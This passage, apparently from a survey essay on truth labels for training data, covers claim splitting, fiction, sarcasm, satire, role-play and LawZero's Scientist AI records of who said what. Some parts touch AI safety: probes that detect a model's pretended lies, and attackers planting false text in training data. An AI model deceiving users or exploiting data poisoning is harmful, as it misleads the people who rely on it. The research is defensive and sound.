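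FActScore's splitting instructions did worse in the examples that Tran and colleagues describe. A sentence about what some people "said they thought" became a plain statement of what they believed. Another sentence claimed that a Facebook post says a series of photos shows the 1918 flu pandemic, and the splitter turned it into two claims with a weaker link to the post. If the photos show something else, the original claim is still true, but a claim that no longer attributes the statement to the post is false.

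Systems that write text also lose frames. Min and colleagues examined an error in Perplexity AI's biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which included the claim that his achievements would prove "as heroic as those of the characters he portrayed". These words appear in Wikipedia as a quotation from Steve Rose, a writer for the *Guardian*, but Perplexity AI presented them as its own statement. Annotators correctly marked the claim "not supported", since Wikipedia supports only the claim that Rose wrote it. A verifier that only matched words would have passed it, so verifiers have to check for frames in the evidence as well as in the claim.

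Verifiers can also miss that a claim is reported rather than asserted. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew the main finding of an earlier version of the study for this reason. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. A judge model counted every mention of a wrong fact as a false statement, including sentences like "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". The count was much higher when the agents could read each other's messages, which had seemed to show that the error was spreading.

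Rodrigues had three other models label each of six facts in 1,832 saved outputs as asserted wrongly, attributed to someone else, asserted correctly or absent. The rate of mentions is the sum of two parts:

wrong facts mentioned = wrong facts asserted + wrong facts attributed

For the main set of travel-planning runs, the average rates per fact were:

| Measure | No messages | All messages shared | Change |
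|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Mentioned | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Attributed | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |

The whole increase in mentions came from attributed facts. With shared messages, the booking agent's teammates produced 50 outputs, of which 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and none asserted it. Models assigned these labels, and people have not yet checked them. The prompts also told the agents to point out discrepancies, and only ten trials used shared messages. In later trials, asserted errors fell or rose slightly, depending on how Rodrigues combined the judges. Still, counting mentions clearly made the problem look much larger than it was.

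The same mistake in a training filter would remove articles that quote a false claim in order to correct it. Separating assertion from attribution costs little, since all the relabelling cost $2.71, or about a hundredth of a cent per label. Developers of training data would need to add one label to Rodrigues's scheme, for correct facts that the text only reports someone else saying, because the scheme counts these as "asserted correct".

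The Harrow Bridge passage shows what happens when a splitter removes every frame, including the novel and the sarcasm.

| Claim as meant | Label | With the frame removed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 | True | The same | True |
| It carries 40,000 vehicles a day | False | The same | False |
| Mayor Ellis said that it is perfectly safe | True | The bridge is perfectly safe | False |
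| If the cables failed, the deck would fall within seconds | True | The cables failed and the deck fell within seconds | False |
| The rust is serious | True | The rust is just decoration | False |
| In Dana Reed's novel, the bridge collapses in 1987 | True | The bridge collapsed in 1987 | False |
| It has never been closed for repairs | True | The same | True |

Read as meant, 6 of the 7 claims are true. Without their frames, only 2 are, so the splitter has added four errors to the author's one. A splitter that kept "said" and "if" but missed the novel and the sarcasm would leave 4 of 7 true. The phrase "In Dana Reed's novel" marks its claim as fiction, but no word in the sentence about the rust marks it as sarcasm.

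## Fiction, satire and sarcasm

The Harrow Bridge passage mentions Dana Reed's novel in the same sentence as the collapse, but readers of the novel itself get no such reminder. The novel might include the sentence "The Harrow Bridge fell into the river in the spring of 1987", which could also appear in a local history. Readers know to take it as fiction only because the book is on the fiction shelf. Readers of a satirical article rely on the name of the website, and readers of a sarcastic remark rely on what they know about its subject or writer.

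A labeller therefore has to read more text than the label covers. The unit can still be a sentence or a claim, but the labeller must know what kind of text it came from to label it correctly. Preparing a training corpus can easily remove this information, for instance when software discards a web page's header or cuts a book into passages. Developers can prevent this by storing the title, site name and genre with every passage before they split it into claims.

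### Truth in a story

*Telling the Tale* (2020) begins with two cases involving the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street". Someone who meets it in a quiz should answer "true", but a naive tourist who asks about it outside the Underground station should hear that it isn't true, because Holmes is fictional. The sentence's label therefore depends on whether the question is about the stories or about London.

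García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* distinguishes the possible uses with sentences about Emma Woodhouse, the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*. The last column below adds the truth label each would get.

| Sentence | Used by | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Woodhouse had lived nearly twenty-one years in the world | Austen, in the novel | None, since Austen does not assert it |
| In *Emma*, Emma Woodhouse had lived nearly twenty-one years | A reader describing the novel | True |
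| Emma Woodhouse is a fictional character | Anyone | True |

Readers describing *Emma* often leave out the words "In *Emma*". In *Truth in fiction*, David Lewis (1978) treated such sentences as if they included the words "in such-and-such fiction". He then had to explain what makes the longer sentence true.

His first idea, as García-Carpintero recounts it, was that a claim is true in a story if it is true in every possible world where the plot takes place. (A possible world is a complete way that things could have been.) The philosopher Saul Kripke had described a case that conflicts with this idea. By coincidence, a real detective might have done everything that Holmes does in the stories, although Arthur Conan Doyle had never heard of him. The plot would then have taken place in our world, but Doyle's name "Holmes" would still refer to nobody. By this first idea, it would not be true in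 the stories that the name refers to someone, but it clearly is.

Lewis's solution was to consider only worlds where somebody tells the story "as known fact". Doyle made his stories up, so our world does not qualify, even if some real events happen to match them.

That still leaves a great many worlds, including some where Holmes has three nostrils, because Doyle never counted them. Lewis therefore kept only the closest ones. On his account, "In story f, A" is true if A is true in those worlds where someone tells f as known fact that differ least from

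1. our world, or
2. the world as the author's community believed it to be.

Under either version, it is true in the stories that Holmes has two nostrils. It is also true that the walk from Baker Street takes longer to Waterloo than to Paddington, though Doyle never wrote this. Inspector Lestrade has type O blood in some of the closest worlds and another type in others, so it is neither true nor false in the stories that he has type O.

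The two versions can give different results where the author's community held a false belief. In one story, Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing a rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) reports the complaint that the snake was a Russell's viper, which cannot climb ropes. On the first version, Holmes was probably mistaken, and Lewis pointed out that the story never quite says he was right. If Doyle's contemporaries believed that vipers climb ropes, Holmes would be right on the second version. Two careful annotators could give the same claim different labels, so the annotation rules have to specify which version to use.

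### Lying narrators and contradictory stories

A common objection to Lewis is that, even within the story, some narrators are not telling known facts. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts of being the best at everything. Listeners understand that Dave is lying. If they imagined a world where he sings the same words as known fact, he really would be the best at everything in that world, and the joke would be lost.

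Lewis replied that in such cases we should consider worlds where the storyteller really does what he pretends to do, which here is to lie. But he admitted he could not explain why pretending to be a liar differs from pretending to be someone who tells the truth.

García-Carpintero adds the example of Julio Cortázar's story "The Continuity of Parks", in which a man reading a novel about a murder plot turns out to be the intended victim. Nobody in the story could plausibly be reporting this as fact. Readers work out what happens by asking what Cortázar wants them to imagine. García-Carpintero concludes that fiction writers invite readers to imagine things and need not pretend to report them. He argues that Lewis's theory survives the objection if it rests on this view of storytelling, which is close to one Lewis later welcomed.

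The reply seems right, and annotators can apply it by asking what the author invites readers to imagine as really happening in the story. A program that put "In the novel" in front of every sentence would present every lie a narrator tells as a fact about the plot.

Stories can also contradict themselves. Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. No possible world contains a contradiction, so Lewis's basic definition would make every claim true in the Holmes stories. Lewis proposed dividing an inconsistent story into consistent parts and counting a claim as true in the story if it is true in at least one part. It is then true in the stories that Watson was wounded in the shoulder, and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both places.

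For this reason, a program should not combine claims labelled "true in the story" into new ones. If it joined the two claims about Watson with "and", it would get a claim that is false in the stories.

### Real streets and dates in novels

Many claims in novels are also true outside them. Suppose the following claims appear in Reed's novel, and the third comes from a witness who is lying.

| Claim | In the novel | In reality |
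|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 | True | True |
| The bridge collapsed in 1987 | True | False |
| A saboteur cut the cables | False | False |
| Inspector Vale lived on Quay Street | True | Not true, as there was no Inspector Vale |

Neither column can be worked out from the other, so each needs its own label. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence about somebody who never existed, like the last claim, is false or neither true nor false. The simplest solution is to keep "In Dana Reed's novel" in the stored claim and leave the bare version without a label.

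It is harder to decide whether Reed asserts that the bridge opened in 1931. Lewis suggested that an author and readers may have an understanding that the fiction will be truthful on general questions, and sometimes on particular ones. He imagined a political exposé by an insider, with characters called "Nicksen" and "Hague", from which readers could learn what had happened. He also warned that an author might be mistaken, or might exploit the understanding to deceive. Most novels don't indicate which details the author checked and which she changed. A developer who wants facts about bridges should therefore check each claim from a novel against other evidence, and should not count the false ones against the novelist.

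Real facts also carry over into stories, and philosophers disagree about how many. García-Carpintero describes a proposal by Stacie Friend that everything true in reality is true in a story unless the work excludes it. Taken literally, this makes facts about the 2016 US election true in the Holmes stories, which one critic finds absurd and another accepts. Labellers can avoid the question by labelling only what the text states and what a reader must infer to follow the plot.

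### How a language model represents fictional truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model represents "Peter Pan can fly" the same way it represents an ordinary fact. They trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it processed five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical truths, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. The fictional set had about 1,200 statements, half of them false, such as "Peter Pan cannot fly".

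Probes trained on any one kind of statement also separated true from false statements of the other kinds. A probe trained only on facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" could classify "Peter Pan can fly" as true. But the overlap was incomplete. Ying and colleagues removed the patterns of activity that all the kinds shared and found others that fictional, empirical and definitional statements had in common. After removing those too, they still found patterns that indicated truth for one kind of statement and were mostly useless for the rest.

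The model seems to treat well-known facts about stories much as it treats facts about the world. The set-up encouraged this, because each statement appeared as a reply to "Please tell me a fact", with no mention of a story. This resembles the quiz, where "true" is the right answer. The experiment didn't test whether the model also represents that no boy called Peter Pan ever flew, or how it handles a page from an unfamiliar novel. Comparing the same sentences with and without "In the story" would help answer the first question.

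It is also unclear how far a model relies on a shared representation of truth when it answers questions. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening a pattern common to all the kinds slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions. Strengthening a pattern specific to one kind slightly increased that preference in most cases.

In another experiment, the user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expected false statements, and Ying and colleagues counted true ones as lies. Probes trained on ordinary statements could hardly detect these "lies", scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the pretence and tested on ordinary statements scored about 0.28, so it tended to get them backwards. One would expect this if the model still partly represented the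 literal truth of each statement while pretending. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, which is a reason to include labelled examples of pretence in any set of truth labels.

### Sarcasm as authors mean it and as readers take it

Readers can tell from a novel's cover that it is fiction, but they have to infer the sarcasm in "Sure, and the rust is just decoration" from the mayor's reassurance two sentences earlier and from what they know about rust.

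*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) measures how often readers can tell whether a tweet is sarcastic. Twitter users each supplied one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones that they had already posted, explained why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and rewrote it to say the same thing sincerely. After checks, the dataset had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones. Three other people then labelled each tweet in a test set of 459, and their majority vote counted as the readers' label.

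| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30 per cent of the sarcastic tweets, and 45 per cent of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. Their labels matched the authors' on 83 per cent of the tweets, but labelling every tweet sincere would have matched on 81 per cent. Agreement between pairs of readers was only 0.36 to 0.39. By the same measure, the table gives agreement of about 0.51 between the readers' majority vote and the authors, so voting probably removed some individual mistakes.

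Sarcasm is harder to recognise when an explicit signal has been removed. Oprea and Magdy re-examined an older collection of tweets whose creators had deleted hashtags such as "#sarcasm" before showing the tweets to annotators. The annotators judged 58 per cent of the tweets that had carried such a tag to be sincere. Some of these judgements may have been right, since people also use the tag to talk about sarcasm. But a developer who strips hashtags while cleaning a corpus will often delete the only evidence of what the author meant.

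People who know the context of a remark can still disagree about whether it is sarcastic. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, gave people descriptions of everyday situations, such as a friend giving a watering can to somebody with no plants, and asked what they would say. The writers rated their own 7,040 replies for sarcasm, and readers who had seen the same situations rated them too. Writers called 31 per cent sarcastic and readers 34 per cent, though the two groups may have disagreed about individual replies. Agreement among readers was moderate, at 0.46 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

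Some disagreement arises because people want different amounts of evidence before calling something sarcastic. The three annotators of *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset in Yoruba, marked 31, 41 and 46 per cent of the same texts as sarcastic. A discussion afterwards showed that they had all noticed the same signs but set different thresholds. Agreement was 0.87 between the two with similar thresholds and 0.67 between the least and most willing to call a text sarcastic. Disagreement also depends on the style of the remark. When trained annotators sorted sarcastic lines from television into types for *Sarc7* (2025), they had most trouble labelling the deadpan, polite and brooding ones consistently.

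Models learn readers' judgements more easily than authors' intentions. Jang and Frassinelli trained three small models on their replies, and each scored 3 to 5 points higher when it learned to predict the readers' labels rather than the authors'. The models also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of sarcasm. One of them, BERT, had an F1 of 0.77 on the online debates it was trained on but only 0.39 to 0.46 on tweets, television dialogue and everyday conversation. Larger models need less training for the task, but GPT-4o scored only 67 per cent on television dialogue in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025). Current models are much stronger, but they cannot recover a signal that has been lost from the text.

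### The literal claim or the intended one

In sentence 4 of the Harrow Bridge passage, the author means that the rust is serious, so that is the claim to label as hers. The literal claim, that the rust is just decoration, can go into the dataset as an embedded claim, like the content of a quotation.

The rewritten tweets in iSarcasm show what the intended claim should look like, and why a program can't produce it by adding "not" to the original. One user tweeted that staring into the fridge without choosing anything is "a cool way to diet". The sincere version says that the user keeps looking into the fridge and walking away with nothing, not that this is a bad way to diet. Another user asked a company whether all its drivers take a course in tailgating. The sincere version is a request to stop its drivers tailgating, so that tweet makes no claim to label.

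Sentence 4 has a similar problem because its author might mean that the rust is serious, that the bridge is unsafe, or that the mayor is talking nonsense. "The rust is serious" is the safest choice because it is closest to the words and the other readings depend on it.

If a developer reversed the truth label of every sentence that readers call sarcastic, most of the reversals would probably be errors. Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier estimates that 8 to 12 per cent of ordinary remarks are sarcastic. At 10 per cent, readers as accurate as those in the iSarcasm study would be right about only 37 per cent of the sentences they called sarcastic. It is better to leave a suspected case without a truth label unless the author marked the sarcasm or several readers who saw the context agree on both the sarcasm and the meaning. This loses some usable sentences but does less harm than reversing labels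 wrongly.

### Satire

Satire raises the same choice between literal and intended claims. In one tweet from the iSarcasm dataset, the writer mocks conspiracy theorists by saying that a video could be fake because "theyve been faking the moon landings for years". The sincere version is that the video is real and the landings happened. A whole satirical article is harder to rewrite this way, because its point is often an opinion about a politician or a fashion, and it may mix invented quotations with real names and events.

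Fact-checkers have dealt with this by giving satire its own rating. Snopes uses "Labeled Satire" for claims from material that its creator or audience describes as satire. Meta's fact-checking programme gave its partners a "Satire" rating for material that a reasonable person might not immediately recognise as a joke. Both ratings describe how to read the material. A training set also needs a verdict on the literal claim, because a joke that people have started to believe is still false.

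An AI system can mistake satire for fact when the source's name is missing. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, answered a question about how many rocks a person should eat by recommending at least one small rock a day. The advice came from an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Google explained that a geology software company had republished the article on its own website, where it no longer appeared under *The Onion*'s name, and that few other pages addressed the question. The same month, AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit.

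A verifier that compared the advice about rocks with the linked page would have marked it "supported". Rating the website would not have helped much either, since a geology company is normally a reliable source on rocks. The verifier would have needed to trace the article to its first publisher or recognise that no geologist would give that advice.

### Role-play

Language models also produce insincere text when users ask them to write dialogue or play a character. A villain's speech, for example, may be full of falsehoods that nobody puts forward as true. An honest system in Evans and colleagues' sense can still write that speech, because honesty rules out only asserting what the system does not believe. Their standard of truthfulness covers everything a system states, so it needs an explicit exception for fiction.

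The April 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published rules for its models, distinguishes defaults that a user must override explicitly from "guidelines" that context can override implicitly (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. This example concerns style and does not permit the model to deceive a user who wants a sincere answer.

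Truth labels must also take context into account. If a model playing a pirate claims to have buried gold under the Harrow Bridge, the claim is part of the performance. If the user then asks, out of character, when the bridge opened, the model's answer is an assertion and can be true or false. The request that began the role-play may be many messages earlier, so a developer who labels single replies has to store the conversation with them and mark where the role-play starts and stops.

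## Recording who said what instead of judging it

All the methods so far need someone to decide whether a claim is true. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, proposes instead to record that a particular person wrote a sentence at a particular time, which is true whatever the sentence says. The model would then estimate how likely the sentence itself is to be true.

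The central part of this "Scientist AI" is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might assign 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. An ordinary language model instead computes the probabilities that particular words come next in a text.

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives two reasons for not training directly on what people write. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that learns from their text also learns how they pursue their goals. Much of what they write is also false. But even a false text is evidence of what its writer said or did. Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but it is true that he wrote it. If engineers use Newton's laws to calculate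 a satellite's path, their report shows which method they used, even if they should have allowed for relativity.

### Two kinds of record

Bengio and colleagues call the conversion of text into such records "epistemic contextualization". Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the same programme, called it a "truthification pipeline", because every statement that comes out of it should be true. Every record belongs to one of two kinds:

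- A factual observation is a direct measurement, a proven statement, or the result of a computation that somebody ran.
- A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, and gives the source, venue and time. It may also mark the utterance as a claim about the world.

The two kinds have different syntax so that the model can easily tell them apart. Anything other than a measurement, computation or proof becomes a communication act, and this includes most text. In his talk, Bengio included even the claims in scientific papers.

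The paper rewrites "Hello!" as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". It converts "Red is the best color" into two records, one stating that Bengio said it and one stating that he prefers red to other colours. The first is safer because it remains true even if he said it only to please a child, in which case the second is false.

Another example is the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The data records only that the FAQ stated this in 2025. The claim itself remains a hypothesis, and Bengio and colleagues expect the model to find it extremely improbable because it conflicts with most of the other data.

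Moral claims are recorded the same way, because people who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true will still agree that somebody said it. A user could still ask the model whether torture is wrong, however. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that its answers would converge on the moral truth, and they limit their case for its accuracy to statements that are determinately true or false.

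### The Harrow Bridge passage as records

Suppose Lena Holt published the Harrow Bridge passage in the *Harrow Gazette* on 4 May 2026. If each sentence becomes one record, the passage yields six communication acts, each with her name, the newspaper and the date.

| Holt wrote | Record | Claims left for the model to assess |
|---|---|---|
| "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and carries 40,000 vehicles a day." | True | It opened in 1931; it carries 40,000 vehicles a day |
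| "Mayor Ellis said last week that it is perfectly safe." | True | Ellis said so; the bridge is perfectly safe |
| "If the cables failed, the deck would fall within seconds." | True | The deck would fall within seconds if the cables failed |
| "Sure, and the rust is just decoration." | True | The rust is serious |
| "In Dana Reed's novel, the bridge collapses in 1987." | True | The bridge collapses in the novel |
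| "It has never been closed for repairs." | True | The Harrow Bridge has never closed for repairs |

All six records are true, even the first, whose traffic figure is wrong. Whoever prepares the data only has to check that Holt published these words, and doesn't have to count vehicles, find out what Ellis said or notice the sarcasm.

A traffic counter's log and the measured thickness of a corroded cable would be factual observations about the bridge. The inspectors' conclusion that the bridge is unsafe would be a communication act, because it is a judgement. A recording of the mayor would provide a communication act with Ellis as the source, whereas Holt's article shows only that Holt attributed the words to Ellis.

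### How the model would learn what is true

When a communication act makes a claim, the model has to treat the truth of that claim as one possible reason why the person made it. The claim's truth is a latent variable, which means that the data do not contain it and the model has to infer it. A component called the Explainer proposes latent variables. Bengio and colleagues require it to include the claim's truth every time, and it can add others, such as the writer's motives. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these variables, and training adjusts the network so that they help to explain the records.

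The target of this training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement has after all the data:

P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>)

Here y is the statement in question, x is any context that comes with it, and D<sub>n</sub> is the set of n records. The prior, P<sub>0</sub>, gives the probabilities before any data and favours explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for so many statements, so a neural network, the Predictor, approximates it.

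Some invented numbers for Holt's traffic figure show how the evidence could add up. Suppose the model starts by giving "The bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day" a probability of 0.5. Holt would print that figure with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. After her article, the probability that it is true is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

Ten websites then copy the article. If the model recognises the copies, the probability stays at 0.89, because the websites would have copied the figure whether or not it was true. If the model treated them as independent reports, each as reliable as Holt's, the odds would rise from 8 to 1 to more than 8 billion to 1. Finally, the model receives the counter's log, which shows about 28,000 vehicles a day. If such a reading is 50 times as likely when Holt's figure is false as when it is true, the probability falls to 0.14. The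 venue and date on each record help the model recognise copies and learn which sources are reliable.

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of the sentence "the Earth is flat". They argue that an ordinary model would learn to repeat it, while a model trained on records of who said what would mainly learn more about the people who say it. The interviewer on the 80,000 Hours podcast objected that existing models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, and said there is better evidence that models absorb biases most people share. Those biases would also be difficult for the Scientist AI. If nearly every source makes the same mistake, the model can detect it only from other evidence, such as a conflicting measurement.

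Bengio and colleagues expect facts to prevail as explanations because one fact can explain many texts. If a compound has a certain property, that explains why chemists in different countries and decades all reported it, though in different words. An explanation that refers only to what people say needs a separate account of each report. Facts also constrain one another. When two people contradict each other, the records of what they said can both be true, but their claims cannot both be true.

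After training, a user would enter "The Harrow Bridge is safe" in the syntax for facts. The answer should be the model's own estimate of whether this is true, not a prediction of what somebody would say. Adding source tags to ordinary training text does not produce such an estimate, because the model still learns only to predict words.

### Requirements without an algorithm

Bengio and colleagues specify what the records must be like but give no finished algorithm for producing them. One difficulty is getting the attributions right, since the theory treats every record as true. If a website credits Einstein with words he never said, the record "Einstein said this" is false, but "This website attributed this to Einstein on 4 May" is true. It is therefore safest to name the page where the software found the text and to treat any author named there as a further claim. Bengio and colleagues expect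 rare errors, and recommend checks on data quality and more cautious predictions where safety is at stake.

An audience member at Bengio's talk worried that attackers could plant false text in the training data. Bengio replied that developers need to make sure text attributed to a web page really comes from that page. A planted claim then enters the data only as something a source said, and it has to compete with other explanations. The paper describes this as a partial defence, since it does not rule out attacks that distort much of the data or target the contextualization software itself.

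Claims also still have to be found, but at a later stage. The Explainer has to consider the truth of any claim an utterance asserts, so something must work out that Holt's remark about rust is sarcastic, that a sentence in Reed's novel is not an assertion, and that "it" in Holt's last sentence means the real bridge. Splitters and verifiers make mistakes about all of these, and the Explainer could make the same ones, but they would probably do less harm here. If the Explainer wrongly explains Holt's words with "The rust is just decoration", the Predictor can give that explanation a low probability. A labelling project that made this mistake would have stored a false claim under her name.

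### How much text one record should hold

The definition requires only that an agent uttered something, which could be a word or a whole book. Other details suggest shorter units. The Predictor accepts only queries of limited length, and Bengio and colleagues expect the statement it judges to be short. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the model would learn to predict whether "the next statement" is true. That statement typically records something from a document.

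Making Holt's whole article a single record would keep every sentence in context, but the Explainer would then have to find at least eight claims in it. A single latent variable for the truth of the whole article would have the same weakness as a single label for a document.

At the other extreme, each claim could have its own record, such as "Holt claimed that the bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day". Such a record can be wrong because it paraphrases the source. Holt was being sarcastic when she wrote, "Sure, and the rust is just decoration", so the record "Holt claimed that the rust is just decoration" is false. A record that quotes her sentence is true however it is interpreted.

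The best compromise seems to be quoting one sentence exactly and linking to the full passage. The sentence is short enough for the Predictor, which can receive the earlier sentences as the context x. The individual claims in the sentence then appear as latent variables, where mistakes in splitting them do less damage.

### Who decides what counts as measured or proved

The definition of a factual observation is strict, and some of the published examples don't meet it. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although this is a conclusion from many measurements, not a single measurement or a proof. *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F, and that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. The temperature is at least computed from thermometer readings, but the claim about smoking is a causal conclusion from many studies.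 Yet Bengio and colleagues also want scientific theories to enter the data as communication acts, so that the model does not have to accept the current consensus.

Wrongly labeling a statement as a fact does more harm than wrongly labeling it as a communication act. A statement labeled as a fact has a posterior probability of 1, which no further evidence can lower. If a true statement is labeled as a communication act, the model can still infer from its source and the other evidence that it is probably true. Developers would therefore do better to follow the strict definition. In research on smoking, the measurements from each study would be factual observations, and the researchers' conclusions would be communication acts.

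Even measurements need careful wording. If the counter on a bridge was faulty, "28,000 vehicles crossed the bridge on 12 May" may be false, but "The counter registered 28,000 vehicles on 12 May" is still true. Similarly, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that scientific data may need its own syntax, because observations can be noisy and experimenters can cheat.

The interviewer suggested that a database of verified facts would give people trained in the humanities "a bit of a heart attack". Bengio replied that a small percentage of errors would make little difference, and that some facts are easy to obtain and hard to dispute. Computers can establish facts in mathematics and computing by checking proofs written in a formal language such as Lean or running a program to see what it outputs. For other scientific statements, the paper leaves the decision about what counts as a fact to the designers of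 the contextualization pipeline, who would have to choose which instruments and institutions to trust.

### Generalising beyond science and mathematics

For politics, history and psychology, the data would consist almost entirely of communication acts. Bengio told the interviewer that the model could not learn without any verified facts, but that these serve mainly to teach it the factual syntax, so their subject hardly matters. After learning from theorems and programs how to state that something is true, the model should be able to use the same syntax for a question about a politician's motives.

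Nobody has shown that this would work, and Bengio and colleagues call the generalization an empirical premise that still needs validation. They argue that the model would get practice in every subject, because each claim somebody makes forces it to estimate the probability of a factual statement. The interviewer could imagine the generalization going well or "completely falling apart". Bengio expects a failure to show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would make the model less useful in those subjects but would not mislead anybody.

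It would be worse if the factual syntax changed its meaning. Where there are no measurements, "X is true" could come to mean "well-informed people say X", and the model would then report expert opinion with high confidence. This is a form of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk), which is to get a model to report what it has worked out instead of what a person would say. Bengio named this kind of drift when asked which part of the programme could prove hardest, and said he could not completely rule it out.

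The paper argues that meanings are unlikely to drift because the same words express both the claim somebody made and the hypothesis that it is true. A deviant meaning would have to fit all the paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements that involve those words, which would require a longer and less probable explanation. This argument is most convincing where measurements exist. When the mayor calls the Harrow Bridge safe, the state of its cables can distinguish "safe" from "officially described as safe". For the motives of a medieval king, the data may contain nothing that separates the truth from what historians agree on.

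Bengio and colleagues propose comparing the model's answers about a claim with its answers about whether people make that claim. They also propose checking that paraphrases and translations get similar probabilities and that contradictory statements do not both get high ones. In the talk, Bengio suggested comparing the meanings of the latent variables with the meanings an ordinary language model has learned for the same words. This comparison would catch a large change of meaning, but it could miss a drift towards what people usually say, because ordinary models learn from the same text.

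A more direct test would be to remove some measurements from the training data and keep only what people wrote about the subject. Researchers could then check whether the model's probabilities match the missing measurements, especially where most writers were wrong.

### Outside criticism and planned experiments

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises an earlier version of the plan, partly because a model cannot find the right causal explanation unless it acts on the world or makes causal assumptions. If two things occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before their effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The response was that such a system would only index human knowledge. However, records can include the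 results of other people's experiments, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the model could learn from the actions of any agent. The objection is therefore strongest for questions that nobody has tested by experiment.

The post also expresses doubt that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality. The current plan uses natural language but faces much the same problem, because the meaning of "X is true" may drift.

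Another objection is that training on human text still produces a model that can play malicious characters. LawZero's answer is communication acts, which make human behaviour something for the model to explain but do not remove its ability to imitate. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would retain enough information to recover ordinary next-word predictions, so someone with unrestricted access could probably still use it to generate text in a character's voice. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask questions only in "fact mode" and filter out questions about how agents behave.

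Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, also mentions critics who think the approach would be less sound in practice than in theory and might arrive too late to matter. Experiments could address the first doubt. Fornasiere and colleagues write that tests of each component at increasing scales are under way, but they report no results. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

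Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, researchers would train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch on contextualized data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. In the other, they would continue training an existing model on contextualized data. The second approach is much cheaper and allows a more capable model, but the paper's mathematical guarantees would no longer apply.

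LawZero found that the benchmark scores of most open models it examined fell after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. So if a model's scores fell after training on contextualized data, researchers could not tell from this alone whether the data had made it less capable.

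## Passages that mislead although each claim is true

Suppose inspectors rate a bridge unsafe, and the city then prints a brochure that reads: "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. Inspectors have examined its cables. It has never been closed for repairs." All three sentences are true, and so is a record that the city published them, but most readers will conclude that the bridge passed its inspection. A verifier that checks one claim at a time would find no errors in the brochure.

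A text made of true claims can also merge two people into one, put events in the wrong order, or suggest a false cause. Some of these errors are false claims that the splitter dropped, and these are easier to fix.

### Two people in one biography

Wikipedia has pages on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, and the model described a single man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Each claim matches Wikipedia's page on one of the two men, so the biography's FActScore is 100 per cent.

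Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone:

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>a∈A<sub>i</sub></sub> 1[a is supported by C<sub>i</sub>]

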